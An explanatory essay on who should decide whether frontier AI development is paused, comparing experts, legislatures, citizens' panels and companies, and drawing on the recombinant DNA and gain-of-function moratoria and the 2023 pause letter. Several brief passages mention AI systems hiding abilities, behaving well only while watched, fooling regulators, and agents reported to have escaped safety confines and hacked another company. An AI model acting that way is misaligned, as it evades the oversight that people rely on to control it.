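# Who should decide whether AI development is paused: experts, public bodies or companies

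## What deciding on a pause involves, and who claims the decision

In early December 2026 the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States decide for themselves whether to pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI held back the training of its most powerful models in September and that Anthropic has put off its next large training run until at least January. President Trump encourages such "self-policing", but the Democrats take over Congress in the new year, and some of them want to impose a pause by law. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI has been developing "too fast" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

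A pause is a temporary stop or delay in training or releasing AI models. People who call for one are mostly concerned with frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability so far. They worry that this capability is growing faster than the means of controlling it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four dangers that a halt would give governments time to address: loss of control over systems that pursue unintended goals, misuse (to design biological weapons, for example), war arising from an arms race, and an extreme concentration of power. A pause would also delay benefits, especially in medicine and science, and could allow a rival who does not pause to pull ahead.

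### Kinds of pause

A company develops and deploys a frontier model in stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. The first is pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The company can then use the model internally, for instance in research for the next model, before releasing it to customers. All of these stages depend on specialised chips and on data centres, the large buildings full of computers where models are trained and run.

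Anthropic's delay concerns pretraining. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also announced a pause on internal use, a trial waiting period of 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to improve later models. Lotz reports that Amodei means this as a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Other proposals target infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in the year, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. Barnett and colleagues sketch a stop on the production of new AI chips, which rival states could verify relatively easily because only a few dozen highly advanced factories make them.

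What a pause achieves depends heavily on which stage of development it covers. Delaying a model's release does not stop it from being stolen or from misbehaving during testing. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, and Barnett and colleagues point out that governments would have to control the running of models instead. A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would slow progress without stopping it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under such a cap.

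What a pause involves also depends on whom it binds. When one company pauses, its managers can start and end the pause as they see fit and no outsider has to verify it, but competitors carry on. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A moratorium binds a whole field, by agreement or by law, until a stated condition is met. It spares a cautious company that disadvantage against competitors the rule covers, but it requires someone with the authority to bind everyone, a way to detect violations, and a condition for ending it that the parties can accept.

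### Five tasks in one decision

Deciding on a pause involves at least five tasks: establishing the facts, judging what risk is acceptable, ordering the pause, enforcing it, and deciding when it ends. Much of the argument over who should decide is confused because one person is talking about establishing the facts and another about ordering the pause.

Establishing the facts means finding out what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm, and how well its safeguards hold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, describes AI risk as extremely hard to estimate. It also warns that if a rule limits the estimated risk, companies have a reason to produce low estimates. It therefore matters who estimates the risk.

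Somebody must also judge how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places this judgment before the risk assessment, so that the criteria are set before the results come in. AI developers mostly handle it through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stated safeguards or a halt. Many developers also consider only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and they do not all use the same baseline. Whoever chooses the baseline makes part of the judgment, because a model may add much less risk if the baseline includes a similar model that a rival already sells.

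Even when the risk is found to be too high, development stops only if someone with authority orders it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single central project to build artificial general intelligence, divides that authority. Any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme danger could trigger a first halt, but longer pauses would need the consent of increasingly senior people. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release across the American industry, so the government cannot block a release by withholding a licence.

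Enforcement is largely an engineering problem. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the tools for enforcing a halt and found no technical obstacle to inspectors visiting data centres and monitoring them continuously. They gave the lowest grade, for tools with no working prototype, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. Most of the plans for a halt that they examined depend on some tools of that kind.

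The last task, ending the pause, has received the least attention. Finke reviewed the major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a single state may leave early. For an agreement on AI, Finke suggests a first period of five years, in which specialists at a new organisation would draft conditions for loosening the limits, which the member states would have to accept. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Any state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

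A hypothetical case shows how the tasks can be divided among different bodies. A company is halfway through training a model. Outside testers report that, once on sale, the model would have a 1-in-500 chance each year of helping somebody shut down a national power grid, but they don't judge whether that risk is too high. Parliament has already set the limit at 1 in 10,000 after a public inquiry. A minister orders the company to stop training, and inspectors confirm that the chips at the data centre are idle. The order lapses once the testers find that new safeguards have brought the risk below the limit. If the company's board had set the limit instead, at 1 in 100, training would have continued despite the same report from the testers.

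### Questions of fact and value judgements

The testers in that example answered a question of fact, which evidence can in principle settle, even if nobody has that evidence yet. Parliament and the board each made a value judgement about how much risk is worth taking for what benefit, which no test result can settle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* breaks this judgement into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends using numerical risk limits to inform decisions but not to dictate them.

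Finke examines the difficulty in the case of a council of experts that would decide when an international agreement could end. Suppose the member states ask the council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A state might accept the council's figures and still reject its verdict, because it cares more or less than the council does about mass unemployment. The states might also all be more cautious than the council, or all bolder. Finke suggests instead giving the council narrower questions, modelled on mathematicians' lists of unsolved problems, such as whether anyone has built a system of a certain ability whose outputs researchers can fully explain. That keeps the experts closer to matters of fact, though someone still has to choose which problems go on the list.

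OpenAI's latest proposal contains the same division. The company wants limits on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a promising basis for setting them. Engineers can measure perplexity, but according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. He did not say which body would make that decision on society's behalf.

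### Three answers

The argument for letting experts decide is that laymen cannot see the danger coming. If a model hides an ability, or behaves well only while it is being watched, the signs are in test results and training records that few people can read. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing policy, told AP that oversight is getting harder as the models get more powerful. A mistake might be impossible to undo, so it would be unwise to wait for visible harm. The public does not vote on whether an aircraft is airworthy, either. Even Sanders, who claims the decision for Congress, relies on this argument. He asked his listeners to disregard his own opinion and heed the experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Experts who hold no shares and face no election would also be freer than most to report bad news.

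Supporters of public bodies argue that nearly all the people who bear the risks of AI have no part in building it and never consented to those risks. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, argues that companies which profit from a product should not be alone in deciding how much risk societies accept, and that governments owe their citizens a duty of care. Voters can dismiss a government that gets this wrong. A government can also bind all the companies in its territory at once and punish those that don't comply. Amodei compares independent evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are required by law and backed by large fines. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill, and may hope for a job there at several times their salary, are in a much weaker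 position.

The companies have the information, since their staff see a model's failures first, and they can stop a run the same day without a hearing or a new law. Competition also tests their choices, because customers and recruits can go elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a single authority misjudges the risk, the mistake affects everyone, whereas several companies with different policies can at least be compared.

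Few people hold any of these positions in pure form. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution", and thezvi quotes that line with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei opposes a general pause, but according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline for legislation would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The current disagreement is about who should handle each task, and whose decision should prevail when those responsible for different tasks disagree.

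### What "committee" can mean

Proposals to let a committee decide on a pause are hard to judge without knowing what kind of committee they mean. An expert panel is a group of appointed specialists whose proper role is to assess and report on the facts, and it usually has no power to order anything. A citizens' panel brings together lay people, often chosen by lot, to hear evidence and recommend a decision. They need no special knowledge because their role is to say what risk people like themselves would accept. An elected legislature can pass a law that binds every company in the country, attach penalties to it and pay for inspectors, but it is slow and has many other things to vote on.

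Some designs combine these categories. The board in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would consist of technical experts, but an act of Congress would give it the power to forbid actions. It would need a simple majority for decisions it could reverse and a larger one for those it might not be able to reverse. Other bodies are less independent than they look. Demis Hassabis, until recently the head of Google DeepMind, has been working on an oversight body that would be a public-private partnership, and Ramos objects that AI companies would have too much influence over how it is funded and run. She fears regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage.

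### Two claims to test

One argument against letting experts decide is that they do not agree. Expert consensus here means agreement among most qualified researchers, based on evidence that others can inspect, so a long list of signatures is not enough. Finke believes that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. If experts are that divided, a government that wants to follow them has no shared judgment to act on. They may be less divided on some questions, though. Researchers who disagree widely about the chance of human extinction may still agree that a particular model can break into a particular computer system, and that could be enough to decide on some pauses.

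The other claim is that agreement among experts would not settle whether to pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) holds that a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a worldwide halt. According to AP, Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 1-in-4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two sides disagree partly about facts, since a future can go very badly without extinction, and Amodei also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. But according to this second claim, even if both sides accepted the same figure for the same outcome, they could still disagree about whether the benefits were worth the risk.

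## Two moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Biologists halted some of their own experiments over safety fears in 1974 and again in 2012, and both times public bodies later took over part of the decision. The first halt covered work on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, and the second covered gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent. The recombinant DNA case has become a standard precedent in debates over new technologies, from gene editing to AI.

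### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

By the early 1970s researchers could insert foreign DNA into a bacterium, which then copied it each time it divided. They mostly used *E. coli*, and this caused concern because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might therefore spread from a laboratory to people outside it.

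Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg responded with an open letter in the journal *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee on the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories, several of whom worked with the technique themselves, admitted that their concern rested on "potential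 rather than demonstrated risk" and that a halt would sacrifice some worthwhile experiments.

The scientists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments had no power to order one, and many other scientists protested. But everybody observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. They discussed how research should proceed much more than whether it should. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. They defined four levels of containment, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and showers on the way out. As a second barrier, researchers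 would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Although nobody had yet measured the risk, the participants ended most of the halt because they believed they could contain it. They planned to start with strict rules and adjust them as they learned more.

On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas. A committee made up mainly of biomedical researchers had drafted them, and the issues were also discussed at public meetings, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. They applied only to research that NIH supported, so private companies could ignore them.

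### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a densely populated city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting about the building in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came, but several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds. In June 1976, a newspaper story about their dispute reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long picked fights with the university.

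Vellucci held a hearing on the day that NIH issued its guidelines. He told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople, according to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). He asked whether such work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent threats to public health, so the council could restrict the research. At a second meeting it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned on the issue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also set up a board of residents to advise on what to do next.

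The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members, and his letter to the city council (City of Cambridge, 1976) describes two designs he rejected. Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan feared that the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of biologists because the subject was so complex. He rejected that because scientists themselves disagreed, and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

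The residents he appointed included the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from the board of a Catholic hospital and a public health nurse. Science for the People counted nine members, none of whom did scientific research. One, however, was a physician certified in infectious diseases. Scheffler describes another, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, which was itself involved in the dispute.

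Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. The board could hire scientific consultants, obtain laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and take questions from residents. Its conclusions were advisory. Cambridge Day reports that the board had seven members, who met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. They also adopted a jury's standard, requiring researchers to show that the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". The burden of proof, meaning the duty to make the case for changing the default, therefore fell on the scientists who wanted to proceed.

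Those scientists largely persuaded the board. In December 1976 it agreed that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. It did not address the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its remit. The members believed that being outsiders had helped them, since they did not have to worry about the universities losing grants or staff. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them.

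Vellucci still wanted a ban, but he voted with the rest of the council, which passed its rules 9–0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it. Laboratories had to train their staff from a written manual, use certified weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment, and check as far as they could whether those bacteria were living in their workers. The safety committee at each institution had to include a member of the community. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment with the weakened strains. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge could not use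 the lower level until a city committee approved it.

The board heard the scientists out and then decided what precautions the city should demand, even though the scientists still disagreed. Laypeople can do this if they have enough time and a question of manageable size.

David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city now forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. By 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to function, and Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules.

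This came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for a laboratory site and worked with the city to revive the rules. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it preferred a city that had already debated the research to one where a debate might start at any moment. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, because residents opposed it so strongly. Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees in Cambridge, but it resisted an annual review of its permit, because the city could then have shut down a plant that had cost the company millions. Companies can evidently accept a strict public rule if they know when the decision is final.

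### The dispute over Asilomar

Sheila Jasanoff and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how societies govern science, have criticised Asilomar for reducing a public question to one of laboratory safety, which scientists could then answer among themselves. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, calls this a long-standing criticism among scholars in the field. It dates from the conference itself, where Science for the People had no representative. The group's Boston-area members told the participants in an open letter that nobody could make such decisions without public participation.

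The participants' motives were mixed as well. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg's later remark that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. The guest list also affected which dangers came up. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets that Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could not explain how an enemy might use the technique. States dealt with that danger separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, which, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, took effect a month after the conference.

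Asilomar's defenders can reply that scientists observed the halt although no law required it, and that the rules changed much as the participants had planned. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that NIH substantially relaxed the rules in January 1980, lowering the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. Many researchers then only had to notify a local safety board. The defenders say NIH relaxed the rules because experience had shown the work to be safer than feared.

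Not everyone accepts that account. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI and genomics, argues that researchers abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade because of growing competition. Scheffler links the federal relaxation to Reagan-era deregulation, although the January 1980 change came a year before Reagan took office. Evidence and pressure probably both played a part, and their effects are hard to separate now.

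Even if the outcome was good, the complaint about who made the decision still stands. Molecular biologists knew best how well a weakened bacterium would stay inside a laboratory, but they had no special authority on whether the neighbours should bear the remaining risk. In Cambridge, a board of residents could have recommended a ban but instead recommended rules close to the scientists' own. That suggests the rules were reasonable, but also that the scientists had less to fear from a public debate than Berg recalled.

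### The gain-of-function pause

By late 2011, two research teams had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists the panel's members as 25 voting specialists and 15 federal agencies without a vote. The board could only advise the journals, and it first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously in one case and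 by 12 votes to 6 in the other.

Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, had announced a 60-day halt to work of this kind. They extended it to about a year and then declared it over themselves, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. One reason they gave for resuming was an NIH workshop on draft rules for funding such research. The researchers waiting to resume thus decided for themselves that the conditions for resuming had been met.

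In 2014 US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories make mistakes. They prompted two opposing statements by scientists. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included the leaders of both ferret studies, answered that such research is essential and can be done safely, and that its risks and benefits are difficult to assess accurately because its results are often unexpected.

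Both groups knew that reliable figures were lacking, but they disagreed about the burden of proof as much as about virology. One group saw the lack of figures as a reason to stop research, and the other saw it as a reason not to make research wait for them.

In October 2014, while scientists still disagreed about the research, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals via the airways. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, but the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The consultation that followed included two symposia at the National Academies and a risk-benefit analysis by a private contractor. NIH also commissioned an ethics review, *Gain-of-Function Research*.

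NSABB reported in May 2016. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* summarises its advice as lifting the pause once a system of oversight was in place. NSABB proposed eight conditions for funding a project that would create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen. Some were largely matters for specialists, such as whether the pathogen could arise naturally and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Others required a value judgement, such as whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks and whether the research was ethically justifiable. Officials turned the advice into White House guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own version that December and lifted the pause for its own funding, after a little over three years and without any consensus among scientists. Officials had in effect replaced the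 general question with a procedure for deciding project by project, above the level of the agency that wanted to fund the work.

The department reviewed only four projects under this procedure in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded one in part and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens, though several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution. Epstein concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

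The wording of the rules also caused trouble over a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH had decided did not fall under the pause. At a hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the federal infectious disease institute, argued over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research there. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that met the government's criteria for special review. An official who interprets a definition can therefore decide whether a pause applies, even if somebody else ordered it.

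President Trump's executive order of May 2025, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", reversed the approach of 2017. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency then issued on terminating or suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A permanent policy came in July 2026, with implementation due in mid-November. In it, the United States Government (2026) says that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks and nobody should do the research "in any circumstance". Borderline research can still receive federal money after a risk-benefit analysis and review by an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

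Scientists remain divided. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban, including its coverage of experiments like those on ferrets, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The COVID-19 pandemic had made the dispute more important but didn't settle it, since Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the virus came from a laboratory or a market. In twelve years the government paused the funding, resumed it case by case and then prohibited part of it. New evidence alone doesn't explain those reversals, because officials also changed their minds about how much risk to accept and whether to judge each project separately or rule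 out whole categories in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In AI, as in these cases, people inside the field warned of potential harm, and governments have to act while qualified researchers disagree. The four containment levels agreed at Asilomar also resemble AI capability thresholds, since both tie stricter safeguards to greater danger.

AI companies differ from the biologists mainly in what could make them stop. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who waited mainly risked being second to publish. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The leading AI companies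 get their money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop them by withholding grants. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, but unlike the biologists, they did not stop.

The federal rules for biology did not cover privately funded research. Commercial users soon accounted for 95% or more of recombinant DNA work, according to Scheffler, and the NIH guidelines did not bind them. The gain-of-function pause had the same limit, as does the 2026 ban, although the government has promised to look into such research. The Cambridge ordinance is a better guide for AI in this respect because it covered both companies and universities. It worked partly because Biogen wanted to be in the city. The bacteria in a Cambridge laboratory also threatened the city's residents first, so the council had a reason to act and could deal with the problem locally.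 A city today could refuse to host a data centre, but its residents would still be exposed to models that companies trained elsewhere.

Containment is also harder to rely on with AI. Asilomar's participants could end their halt because they had physical barriers and expected to have bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. AI developers also test their models in closed environments, but Homeland Security Newswire reports that OpenAI's agents have already escaped their safety confines and hacked another company.

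## The open letter of March 2023 and the split among AI researchers

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models. The institute wanted a halt like the biologists' of 1974, and its letter cited Asilomar as a precedent. By the end of the month, more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives had signed, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other prominent researchers rejected the letter, for very different reasons.

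### How the letter divided the decision

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Most AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though the institute soon suggested a threshold of training compute.

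The signatories said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Laboratories would still write the safety rules jointly with independent experts, and outside experts would audit the results. Governments would enforce the pause if necessary, set up new regulators and track large concentrations of computing power.

The letter did not specify who should judge how much risk is acceptable. Its signatories wanted laboratories to hold off building powerful systems until "we are confident" of good results and manageable dangers, but the letter did not make clear who "we" are. It also lacked a clear condition for ending the pause, whereas the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence has two. The letter's proposed rules were meant to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The residents' board in Cambridge applied almost the same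 standard to recombinant DNA, but there laypeople decided whether the scientists had met it.

### The replies

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, opposed any pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, the transcript of an online conversation between them, LeCun argued that governments should regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but leave research alone. He believed human-level AI was so distant that nobody could yet work out how to make it safe, just as nobody could have designed seat belts before cars existed. If a small trial of a product revealed real harm, he would stop that product and let the research continue.

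Ng thought Asilomar was a poor analogy. A laboratory virus could plausibly start an epidemic, and no government could recall it, whereas governments can make companies shut down their servers. He thought that an AI escaping human control would remain implausible for decades at least. OpenAI's agents have since escaped a closed environment, though that is far short of the takeover Ng had in mind. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng added that a pause could work only if governments intervened, and that their intervention would do even more damage to innovation and competition. He also objected to governments pausing technologies "they don't understand", according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). This objection is about who is competent to decide, and it would apply to a legislature even if the danger were real.

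Someone in the audience asked why LeCun opposed the pause when Yoshua Bengio, an equally eminent researcher and an old friend of his, had signed the letter. LeCun said the reason was partly political, because Bengio was more troubled by companies controlling a technology for profit. This is LeCun's account, not Bengio's, and LeCun worked for one of those companies. But if he was right, they disagreed partly about politics, on which neither has any special authority.

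Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter for a different reason, although it cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models in support. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they said the letter distracted people with imaginary "powerful digital minds" from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

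They agreed that tech leaders should not decide, but they didn't trust academics to decide either, because many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of models. They did not explain how these people would take part or what would happen if they disagreed. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was concerned about present harms too and that people could work on both.

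OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Mitchell likewise told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Altman also disclosed that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4. A halt that spring would therefore have done little to slow the leading company, unless it lasted well beyond the six-month minimum.

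No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The institute believed that the companies wanted a pause but feared falling behind. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment at first, and that a spokesman for Anthropic said only that it was helpful for people to debate approaches to safety. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, thought it had made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious and had probably slowed them down, but he admitted that nobody could know.

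### The Statement on AI Risk

Two months later, many of the people who had disagreed about the letter signed a joint statement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio and Russell, who had signed the March letter, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of three leading AI companies. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

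The organisers kept the sentence short partly to avoid objections to small details, and it contains no policy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that this attracted the company heads because they could draw attention to the power of their technology without limiting what they might do later. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, hoped that the statement would lead people to think about policies. Both could be right. Altman's signature in May was consistent with his criticism in April, because he had not denied the danger in April and was not endorsing a pause by signing.

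People who agree that AI could be catastrophic can disagree about a pause because they expect different results from it or weigh its effects differently. Suppose three researchers, all of whom could have signed the statement, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. The first expects a pause to halve that chance, because safety research would catch up. The second expects a pause to raise it to 12%, because the most careful developers would stop and the others would overtake them. The third shares the first one's forecast but still opposes the pause, because it would delay new medicines for people who are ill now.

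### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Such disagreements came up in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. All the participants believed that AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, recounts that they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help. The organisers found nobody to argue for the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it.

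Some participants preferred to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and then pause for as long as the leading developers could without losing their lead. However, people might not recognise the right moment. David Manheim wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and a pause that would last until it was ready to examine new frontier models. Others wanted a total stop, because a deceptive AI could fool a regulator or do harm while being tested.

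These proposals would also put different people in charge. A company with a clear lead could carry out a well-timed pause alone, but Manheim's version needs a public agency, and a total stop needs governments willing to pressure other countries. People who say they support a pause may therefore disagree about who should have the power to order it.

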